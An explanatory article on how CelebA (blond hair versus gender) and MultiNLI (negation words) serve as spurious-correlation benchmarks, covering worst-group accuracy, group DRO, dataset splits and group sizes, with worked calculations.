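# CelebA and MultiNLI as tests of spurious correlation: how the attributes are chosen and what happens to group accuracy

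## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

Machine-learning researchers use the datasets CelebA and MultiNLI to test whether a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, relies on a feature that is only correlated with the right answer. Both datasets were built for other purposes. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with traits such as hair colour and glasses. In the usual test, a model has to recognize blond hair but may rely on the person's gender instead. MultiNLI holds pairs of English sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here a model may rely on a word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Researchers still use both datasets this way, for instance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

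Training adjusts a model until its answers fit a set of examples, so the model can come to rely on any pattern that improves the fit. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that picked up on a metal token technicians lay in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position carried information about how common the disease was. Such a model can score well on average and still give wrong answers for patients whose X-rays don't fit the pattern.

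### What makes an attribute spurious

The label is the answer the model must predict. An attribute is some other property of the input, such as the ground an animal stands on or the presence of a certain word. Researchers call an attribute spurious when it correlates with the label in the training data but, in their view, should not decide the prediction. They can check the correlation by counting examples, but whether the attribute should decide the prediction is a judgement.

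For language, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that someone with knowledge of the subject has to pick out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability. Nearly every individual feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so ruling out all correlated features would rule out almost everything. Correlation also doesn't show whether changing a feature would change the label, since either can be true without the other.

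Statisticians use a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and brightness therefore correlate, though changing the tide would not change the brightness. Brightness still predicts the tides fairly well, so a correlation can be spurious in this sense and useful for prediction.

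Machine-learning researchers rarely define spurious correlation causally. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of the papers, was that it would not hold in new data. Others were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could count more than once. The X-ray token is objectionable on all four grounds, so calling it spurious is uncontroversial. Other correlations are objectionable on only some of them. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and the correlation is stable, but a filter that uses it will wrongly flag harmless mentions.

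Even among words, a model should ignore some spurious features but needs others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the given label. Spielberg's name scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to understand the review but can't judge the review from that word alone. Joshi and colleagues count both as spurious because they measure spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes practically every feature of language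 spurious to some extent. Negation words, the attribute in MultiNLI, are like "not" in the film review, so a model shouldn't be required to ignore them.

Formal definitions tend to hide the judgement involved in calling an attribute spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This is false of the training data, where the difficulty arises because the attribute predicts the label rather well. The definition can only be true of other data, or of an idea of the task, that the researcher has in mind.

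### Groups and the two accuracies

To find out whether a model leans on an attribute, researchers sort the examples into groups. A group contains all examples that share one label and one value of the attribute. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels and $|\mathcal{A}|$ attribute values there are

$$m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$$

groups: four in CelebA (two labels, two attribute values) and six in MultiNLI (three labels, two attribute values). A group that is rare because it goes against the correlation in the training data is a minority group.

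Let $f(x_i)$ be the model's answer for example $i$ and $y_i$ the correct label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is the share of all $n$ test examples that the model gets right:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Accuracy on a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples is the same share within the group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these:

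$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{wg}} = \min_{g}\,\text{Acc}_g.$$

Average accuracy is thus a weighted mean of the group accuracies, with weights $n_g/n$, and a small group hardly moves it. An invented example shows how little. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, the cows mostly on grass and the camels mostly on sand, and two models produce these results:

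| Group | Pictures | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 480 | 475 (99.0%) | 460 (95.8%) |
| Cows on sand | 20 | 8 (40.0%) | 17 (85.0%) |
| Camels on sand | 460 | 451 (98.0%) | 440 (95.7%) |
| Camels on grass | 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 34 (85.0%) |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 956 (95.6%) | 951 (95.1%) |

Model A has the higher average accuracy but gets most cows on sand wrong. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, compared with 85% for model B. A rule that used only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, would still average 94%, but its accuracy would be 0% in both minority groups.

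Model A's failure is visible only when its results are grouped by both label and attribute. Its accuracy is 95.6% on both grass and sand when the results are grouped by ground alone, and 96.6% for cows and 94.6% for camels when they are grouped by animal alone. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that researchers use these simpler groupings for other questions. Grouping by label alone is used to study rare classes. Grouping by attribute alone, for instance by demographic category, is used in a branch of fairness research that tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off category.

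Model A makes fewer mistakes if new pictures have the same group proportions as the table, but it may do very badly on a farm in a dry country. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy a model could get if the proportions of the groups changed but the kinds of pictures within each group stayed the same. It is therefore a cautious measure. Ye and colleagues question whether it is always the right thing to optimize, since methods that raise it often lower the average and context such as grass can be a useful cue. It is also noisy when the group is small. With 20 cows on sand, a single picture changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

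### Standard training and group DRO

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model settings $\theta$ with the lowest mean loss over the training examples. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

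The training objective is not defined in terms of groups, but their sizes still affect it. If the training set had the proportions in the table, cows on sand would have 2% of the weight in the mean loss. Reducing their average loss by 1.0 would lower the objective by 0.02, while reducing the average loss on cows on grass by only 0.05 would lower it by 0.024.

Using the attribute is also a sensible thing for such a model to do, as long as new data resemble the old. Yang and colleagues show this with Bayes' theorem. They divide the input $x$ into core features, which really indicate the label, and an attribute $a$, and write the probability of label $y$ as a product:

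$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The attribute enters through the middle factor. In the invented data, 96% of cows, 8% of camels and 52% of all animals stand on grass. If a picture shows grass but the animal is too blurred to recognize, the factor is therefore 0.96/0.52, or about 1.8, for "cow" and 0.08/0.52, or about 0.15, for "camel". When the animal is perfectly clear, the factor for the correct label is 1 and the grass adds nothing. The final factor, $P(y)$, does not depend on the attribute, so a rare label starts with a low probability whatever the background. Low accuracy on a minority group can therefore come from the correlation, the rarity of its label or both, and worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

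Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) puts the groups into the objective. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the work that made CelebA and MultiNLI into tests of this kind, minimize the mean loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

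Group DRO aims to train a model that does well under every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted mean of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them, so it is enough to keep the largest one low. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to one. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then adjusts the model, scaling the adjustment for each example by the weight of its group. As the loss on one group falls, weight moves to another. Large neural networks, however, can fit every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so the mean and the maximum nearly coincide, and group DRO can correct little unless something prevents the perfect fit.

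Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example. At test time the model receives only the picture or the pair of sentences. It can see sand in a picture, but it can't look up that the picture belongs to "cows on sand" and switch to a special rule. Researchers use the test set's group labels only to compute accuracies. Many methods that don't use group labels in training still use them at another stage. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven training methods, four of which ignore the attribute in training, and chose the final settings for all seven by worst-group accuracy on held-out examples with known groups.

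### Where the attribute comes from

All of this requires someone to have named an attribute. Often the dataset already includes it as an annotation, and a researcher can pair one annotated trait with another without collecting new labels, as with blond hair and gender in CelebA. The choice of gender also reflects a social concern that models pick up associations with demographic traits. For MultiNLI, the attribute came from earlier research on annotation artifacts, which are patterns left in a dataset by the way people were asked to write or label it. That research found that negation words are associated with contradiction in sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers.

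Researchers can also build the correlation into a dataset. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds so that every group was large enough to measure its accuracy.

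They could do this because they controlled how the images were made, and they note that they could not produce more examples of the rare groups for the other datasets. This difference affects how a gap between groups can be interpreted. In Waterbirds, the choice of background depended on nothing about the bird except its kind. In a dataset of found photographs or sentences, the attribute comes with other differences, and the examples in a rare group may be unusual in unrecorded ways. Constructing a dataset still requires a judgement about which attributes are irrelevant. Bell and Wang observe that Waterbirds assumes background is irrelevant to telling the birds apart, which a birdwatcher might dispute.

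Researchers do not choose the spurious attribute at random. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) note in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that benchmarks of this type are typically designed so that conventional training does poorly on some groups. A large accuracy gap on such a benchmark is therefore partly a result of how the attribute was chosen, and it does not estimate how badly models would do on an attribute chosen at random. The groups also cover only the correlation that researchers have named. If most of the cows in the invented example faced left, a model could rely on that too, and none of the four groups would show it.

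## CelebA: blond hair as the label, gender as the attribute

In the standard CelebA test, hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious attribute. The two roles are easy to confuse, partly because "attribute" is also CelebA's term for every property in the dataset, including hair colour. Here "trait" means any of those properties, and "attribute" means only the spurious one.

### The pictures and their traits

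Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, introduced CelebA to train and test a system that recognizes traits such as smiling or wearing a hat in pictures with varied poses and lighting. Recognizing these traits helps to verify a person's identity and to search image collections. One part of the system finds the face, another turns it into a list of numerical features, and a simple classifier for each trait then predicts whether that trait is present. The system learned to find faces from the trait labels alone, without marked face locations, and did so better when trained on more traits.

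A long list of traits was therefore useful to Liu and colleagues, even if some of the traits tended to occur together. When they clustered the traits by the weights their network had learned, "attractive" and "heavy makeup" were in the same cluster. They took this as a sign that the network had captured how traits relate, though in a test of spurious correlation the same regularity would count as a fault.

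Liu and colleagues selected the pictures from an existing collection, CelebFaces, and describe them as photographs of celebrities by professional photographers. A labelling company then marked forty yes/no traits and the positions of five facial landmarks in every picture. Liu and colleagues describe the labelling in one sentence, without defining blond or giving the number of people who judged each picture. In a footnote to the 2014 preprint, they add that the traits describe the "dominant" face where a picture contains several.

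MMLAB's download page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, about twenty per person. The pictures have roughly 8.1 million trait labels in total. MMLAB, the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that released the dataset, took the pictures from the Internet and permits only non-commercial research with them.

Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by person. They used pictures of 8,000 people to train the networks, pictures of another 1,000 to train the classifiers for individual attributes, and pictures of the last 1,000 for testing. Researchers now use the second part as a validation set, which is a set of held-out examples for choosing a model's settings. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, guess from the similar group proportions that the split is random, but it keeps all pictures of one person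 together, so a model can't do well on the test set by memorizing which people were blond in training.

### The choice of blond hair and gender

Sagawa and colleagues (posted in 2019, published in 2020) used two of CelebA's forty attributes, Blond_Hair as the label and Male as the spurious attribute, and kept the official split. They say they used CelebA to examine how models can learn spurious associations between a label and demographic information "like gender and ethnicity".

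That motive explains the choice of gender fairly well. CelebA has no column for ethnicity, and its only plainly demographic columns are Male and Young. Sagawa and colleagues give no reason for preferring blond hair to the other traits, so any explanation of that choice is an inference. The code they released lets others pick different columns.

One plausible reason is that blond men are rare but still numerous enough to measure a model's accuracy on them. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, men make up 99.96% of the training pictures with a moustache and 99.63% of those with a bald head. That leaves about three women with moustaches and fourteen bald women among more than 160,000 pictures, far too few to measure accuracy.

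Hair colour also suits the purpose because, unlike a beard, it isn't something people usually use to tell men from women. Most readers will accept without argument that gender should not decide whether someone's hair is blond. Sagawa and colleagues may also have chosen the pair because standard training does badly on blond men. Bell and colleagues describe such selection as typical of these benchmarks, but the original paper doesn't confirm it for CelebA.

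The label only marks whether someone is blond, so "not blond" is a mixed class. Sagawa and colleagues call it "dark", but it also includes grey-haired and bald people. Based on the figures in *SwordBench*, the training set contains about 5,900 pictures of grey-haired men and 3,700 of bald men. If nearly all of these are labelled not blond and few show men who are both grey and bald, they make up about one in seven pictures of non-blond men. A model can rule out blond hair in the pictures of bald men without judging any colour.

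### The four groups

Crossing the two columns gives four groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list their sizes in all three parts of the dataset, and Chakraborty and colleagues give the same numbers:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
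| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 182 | 180 |
| All pictures | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men are the only very small group in CelebA. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) correctly describes non-blond pictures as plentiful for both genders, with the imbalance lying within the blond class. Blond women follow the correlation and make up 94% of that class, but they are only the third-largest group in the training set, where non-blond women outnumber them by three to one. Waterbirds, by contrast, has two large groups that follow the correlation and two small ones that go against it.

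A resampled version of CelebA does have the Waterbirds pattern. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a method for training classifiers that rely less on spurious correlations, introduces this variant, called CelebA\*. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. Blond women are a majority group there, so results on CelebA\* and on the original dataset are for different problems.

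Blond men are so rare in the original training set because few pictures show blond people, slightly fewer than half show men, and hair colour is correlated with gender. Four groups of equal size would have about 40,700 pictures each. Only 14.9% of the training pictures show blond people and 41.9% show men, so even if hair colour had nothing to do with gender, there would be only about 10,200 blond men, a quarter of the equal group size. The correlation reduces this by a further factor of about seven, to 1,387.

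Sagawa and colleagues kept the official split, so the correlation is also present in the test set, where 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men are blond. They write in the caption to their first figure that the correlation in the training data does not hold at test time. For CelebA, that is true only of how they score the models, because worst-group accuracy treats a group of 180 pictures the same as a group of 9,767. A model can still raise its average accuracy on the same test set by using gender.

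The test set has only 180 pictures of blond men, which limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy on that group. Each picture counts for 0.56 percentage points. If a model gets about half of them right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is 3.7 points even if the pictures are independent of one another. They probably are not, because the dataset has about twenty pictures per person, and a model that has trouble with one man's face or hair may get several of his pictures wrong. Nine men who were blond in every picture would be enough to fill the group, although the real number may well be higher, since people change their hair.

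The 2015 evaluation could not have revealed poor accuracy on blond men, because Liu and colleagues reported each trait's accuracy over the whole test set. Their best system reached 95% for blond hair. Blond men are 0.9% of the test pictures, so a system could misclassify all of them and still score 99%.

### What gender alone predicts

Suppose a model could see only whether the picture shows a man or a woman. The training counts give it these probabilities:

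$$P(\text{blond} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{22{,}880}{22{,}880 + 71{,}629} \approx 24.2\%,$$

$$P(\text{blond} \mid \text{man}) = \frac{1{,}387}{1{,}387 + 66{,}874} \approx 2.0\%.$$

Well under half of each gender is blond, so the most accurate rule based on gender alone is to answer "not blond" for everybody. This rule is right for 85.1% of the training pictures and 86.7% of the test pictures, with 100% accuracy on both non-blond groups and 0% on both blond groups. Answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right only 55.1% of the time, because most women in the dataset are not blond.

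CelebA differs from the invented cows and camels, where the background alone gave 94% accuracy, and from Waterbirds. A correlation coefficient between two yes/no properties has size 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either one determines the other. It is 0.87 for bird type and background in the Waterbirds training set, but only 0.31 for blond hair and gender in CelebA. In CelebA\*, however, a rule that called all women blond and all men not blond would be right for 98% of the training pictures.

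Gender can still influence a trained model because training minimizes a loss, which can fall even when the number of wrong answers stays the same. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that uses only the overall frequency of blond hair does best by giving everyone a 14.9% chance of being blond, for a mean loss of 0.42. If it also uses gender, it can give women 24.2% and men 2.0%, which lowers the mean loss to 0.36. Both models would label everyone as not blond, but standard training would still favour the second.

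Gender is also easy for a network to extract. Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell people apart, without any trait labels, and found units whose activity changed with the person's gender. A model can therefore use both hair colour and gender.

The Bayes calculation for the cows and camels works here too, and it is simpler in terms of odds. Assume that blond hair looks the same on men and women, and so does non-blond hair. For a person of gender $a$, the odds of being blond are then

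$$\frac{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{hair}, a)}{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{hair}, a)} = \frac{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{blond})}{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{not blond})} \times \frac{P(\text{blond} \mid a)}{P(\text{not blond} \mid a)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the hair, meaning how much more likely the hair is to look like this if the person is blond than if they are not. The second is the odds that the person is blond before the hair is considered, about 1 to 3.1 for women and 1 to 48 for men. The model should answer "blond" when the product exceeds 1, so the evidence must exceed 3.1 for a woman and 48 for a man. If the model ignored gender, the threshold would be 5.7 for everyone, only because blond people are a minority. If the two labels were also equally common, the threshold would be 1.

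Suppose the hair in a photo is ten times as likely to look the way it does if the person is blond as if they are not. A model that ignores gender would give a 64% chance of blond. A model that uses gender would give 76% for a woman and 17% for a man, so it would predict "blond" for her and "not blond" for him. If the hair is unmistakable, say 1,000 times as likely to look that way if the person is blond, the second model would give even the man a 95% chance and predict "blond" for both.

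*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) gives the common explanation that models learn to use "male" as a sign of "not blond" because only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. The counts support the direction of this effect, since 85.1% of all the pictures are labeled "not blond", compared with 98.0% of the pictures of men. But some mistakes on blond men may have nothing to do with gender. If a blond man's hair favors "blond" by a factor of 4, even a model that ignores gender gets him wrong, because blond hair is rare overall. If the factor is 20, only a model that uses gender gets him wrong.

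Because blond hair is rare in CelebA, the best rule based on gender alone answers "not blond" for both women and men. If blond and non-blond pictures were equally numerous, with the same mix of men and women within each class as now, about 65% of the women would be blond. The best rule would then answer "blond" for women and "not blond" for men.

Swapping the label and the attribute changes the task. *SwordBench* cites Sagawa and colleagues but makes Male the main trait to predict. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), a study of how models amplify bias, deliberately forms its groups by hair colour and counts Male among the other traits. Idrissi and colleagues give the roles correctly in their table but reverse them in one sentence, which refers to a "male" class and a "blond" attribute. The swap leaves the four groups of pictures unchanged, but the best rule based on hair colour alone would then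 be to answer "woman" every time, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people. That rule would be right for 58.1% of the training pictures and wrong for every man.

In Sagawa and colleagues' setup, comparing accuracy on blond men and blond women shows more about a model's use of gender than worst-group accuracy alone, because both groups have the same rare label. A model that always predicts "not blond" fails equally on both, whereas one that uses being male as evidence against blond hair should do worse on the men. Some of that gap may have other causes, since blond men and blond women may differ in hair length, shade or styling, and the labellers may have judged their hair differently.

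## MultiNLI: negation words as the attribute

The spurious attribute in MultiNLI is the presence of a negation word. Negation words change what a sentence means, so this choice of attribute is easier to dispute than the one in CelebA.

### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

Williams, Nangia and Bowman, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI as a test of how well models understand sentences. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. These examples come from the dataset:

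| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

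The second pair is neutral because a lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products but need not be fond of cheese.

MultiNLI has about 433,000 pairs and follows the design of an earlier dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. Williams and colleagues thought captions were too short and simple for a demanding test, so they took their premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations.

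Williams and colleagues used existing sentences as premises and paid 387 online crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Workers saw one premise at a time and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore almost equally common in MultiNLI, whereas only 14.9% of CelebA's training pictures show blond people.

Negation is a quick way to write the third sentence, the contradiction. If a premise entails a sentence, it contradicts that sentence's negation. A worker who has read "The shop sold bread and milk" and written "The shop sold food" can add one word to get "The shop sold no food". Writing a contradiction without negation, such as "The shop sold only shoes", takes a little more thought.

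The workers do not seem to have copied the use of negation words from their instructions. In Williams and colleagues' prompt for non-fiction, the premise describes a man under arrest, and the example of a definitely incorrect sentence has him roaming freely, with no negation word. The prompts for other kinds of text had their own examples, so this is only partial evidence.

### What a model can guess from the hypothesis alone

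In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether such habits reveal the label. They trained fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. If the hypotheses contained no clue to the label, the program could do little better than always giving the most frequent label, which is right for about a third of the pairs.

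Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same kind of test with a neural network that reads the words in order, and got similar results. In the table, "matched" pairs come from kinds of text that also occur in the official training set, and "mismatched" pairs from kinds that don't.

| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
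|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

Both classifiers did far better than guessing, but by a smaller margin on MultiNLI than on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of text may reduce the bias. Hypothesis-only models remain a standard check for artifacts. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one from ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model.

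A model given only the hypothesis can score well without relying on an artifact. Poliak and colleagues tested such a network on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most frequent label. In one of the six, software had produced the hypotheses from templates. The network could correctly reject "The campaign was sentient" because campaigns are never sentient, which is knowledge of the world, even if a test of inference isn't meant to measure it.

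To find the words behind the clues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. PMI is zero if they are independent, positive if they occur together more often than independence would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

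Rare words can get high scores by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's raw count for each label. Suppose a word occurs five times, always in contradictions. Its PMI with contradiction would be about 1.10 (ln 3) from the raw counts. After the addition, contradictions make up only 105 of 305, and the score drops to about 0.03. The score of a word that occurs 5,000 times, 76% of them in contradictions, drops only from 0.82 to 0.79. The ranking therefore favours words that are both common and strongly tied to a label.

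Gururangan and colleagues publish the ranking and the word frequencies, but not the scores. They name "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as strong indicators of contradiction. Poliak and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label, and report values for SNLI. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted were in contradictions, as were 84% of the 31 occurrences of "no". The share for "sleeping" was 88%, because a person who is asleep can't be doing what the caption describes. Poliak and colleagues attribute such words to the task, which neither guided workers towards less obvious sentences nor rewarded them for writing them.

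Negation is one of many artifacts. Each of the five words most associated with contradiction in MultiNLI occurs in at most 7.6% of contradiction hypotheses. Vague words such as "some" and "something" are associated with entailment, and "because" and "many" with neutral. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of SNLI's artifacts to an example in its guidelines, where the entailed sentence mentions "animals" that are "outdoors". In the example's contradiction, the pets are on a couch, and the sentence has no negation word.

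Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText classifier to split each test set into easy pairs, whose labels it predicted correctly from the hypothesis, and hard pairs, whose labels it did not. They then tested three neural models that take both sentences as input. On matched MultiNLI, the best model scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard pairs, and the weakest scored 85.3% and 55.8%. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on easy pairs and 72.7% on hard pairs.

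Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop in accuracy on the hard pairs fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the pairs that fastText gets right by counting words may also be easier for a model that compares the two sentences properly. The models also didn't rely on the artifacts alone, since they got some of the hard pairs right and fastText got all of them wrong.

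### The four-word list

Sagawa and colleagues based their attribute on this research. They count an example as negated if the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and they ignore negation in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues had introduced these four words with "negation words such as", but Sagawa and colleagues treated them as a complete list. Idrissi and colleagues describe the list as limited but kept it so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

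The list leaves out "not" and its contraction "n't", the usual ways to negate an English verb, as well as "none", "neither" and "without". The contradiction in the table above contains "didn't" but still belongs to the group without negation. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate negation with a sentence from SNLI that the rule would also miss: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

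Williams and colleagues print ten randomly chosen pairs, and four of the hypotheses contain "not", "n't" or one of the four listed words. The list catches the two with "No one" and "never", both contradictions. It misses one with "didn't" and a neutral one saying that some money was "still not enough". Ten pairs are far too few to estimate how much negation the list misses overall.

A broader definition of negation than the four-word list would find more of it. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) used a detector that also recognizes words such as "impossible", "careless" and "deny". This kind of detector finds negation in 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English, whereas the four-word list marks 7.1% of MultiNLI's training pairs. The narrow list may not explain the whole difference, because negation also tends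 to be rarer in datasets made for testing models. Hossain and colleagues examined eight such datasets, not including MultiNLI, and found negation in at most 16% of sentences in seven of them.

Because the list of negation words omits words such as "not", group accuracy can hide some errors. Suppose a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction and therefore misclassifies entailed hypotheses that contain it. These errors count towards the group of entailments without negation, which has tens of thousands of examples, so they may hardly lower its accuracy.

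### Why the data have a new split

Williams and colleagues released MultiNLI with 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. They keep the test labels private, and researchers submit predictions to an online leaderboard. Sagawa and colleagues could not get accuracy for each group from the leaderboard, so they pooled the training and development pairs, removed those whose annotators had not agreed on a label, and randomly split the rest into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

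The new test set has about 124,000 pairs, roughly 900 of which are entailments with a negation word. If the official training set had been kept and accuracy measured on the 20,000 pairs in the development set, this group would have had only about 150 pairs, assuming the proportions of the new training set. For a model that gets two thirds of the group right, the larger test set reduces the standard error from 3.9 percentage points to 1.6. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so MultiNLI gives a more precise measurement of its smallest group.

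The new split also has costs. Models train on 206,175 pairs, just over half the official number. Half of the development pairs come from kinds of text that the official training set leaves out, and pooling puts some of them into the new one. Williams and colleagues also kept each premise within one part of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues mention only a random shuffle, and if they shuffled the pairs individually, many premises now appear in both training and testing. When three hypotheses share a premise, the chance that all three land in the same part is only

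$$0.5^3 + 0.2^3 + 0.3^3 = 16\%.$$

Accuracies on this version are therefore not comparable with those on the official leaderboard. The labels were also checked less than those of the official test set. Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each development and test pair, but not the training pairs. About 95% of the pooled pairs come from the official training set, so these pairs have only the label the writer intended.

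### The six groups

Idrissi and colleagues list the sizes of the six groups in the training set:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word | Share of the label with a negation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 2.9% |
| All pairs | 191,504 | 14,671 | 7.1% |

The two minority groups are entailments with a negation word (0.7% of the training set) and neutral pairs with a negation word (1.0%). In their introduction, Sagawa and colleagues instead use contradictions without a negation word as an example of a group in which the correlation does not hold. That group has 57,498 examples and makes up 84% of all contradictions. A model that predicted contradiction only when one of the four negation words appeared would fail on it, but standard training gives the group a large weight because it is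 common.

The presence of a negation word is much more informative about the label than its absence. Among pairs with a negation word, 76.1% are contradictions, 13.6% are neutral and 10.4% are entailments. Among pairs without one, the shares are 30.0%, 34.8% and 35.2%, close to a third each. The correlation coefficient between containing a negation word and being a contradiction, both treated as yes/no properties, is 0.25. That is a little below the 0.31 for blond hair and gender in CelebA and far below the 0.87 in Waterbirds.

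The counts also give a PMI for the four words taken together. Without smoothing, it is

$$\log\frac{0.761}{0.333} \approx 0.83$$

for contradiction, compared with −0.90 for neutral and −1.17 for entailment.

### What negation alone predicts

Suppose a model could see only whether the hypothesis contains one of the four words. The most accurate rule would be to answer "contradiction" if it does and "entailment" if it does not, because entailment is slightly the most common label among the remaining pairs. The rule is right for 11,158 of the 14,671 negated pairs, or 76.1%. Over the whole training set it is right for

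$$\frac{11{,}158 + 67{,}376}{206{,}175} \approx 38.1\%.$$

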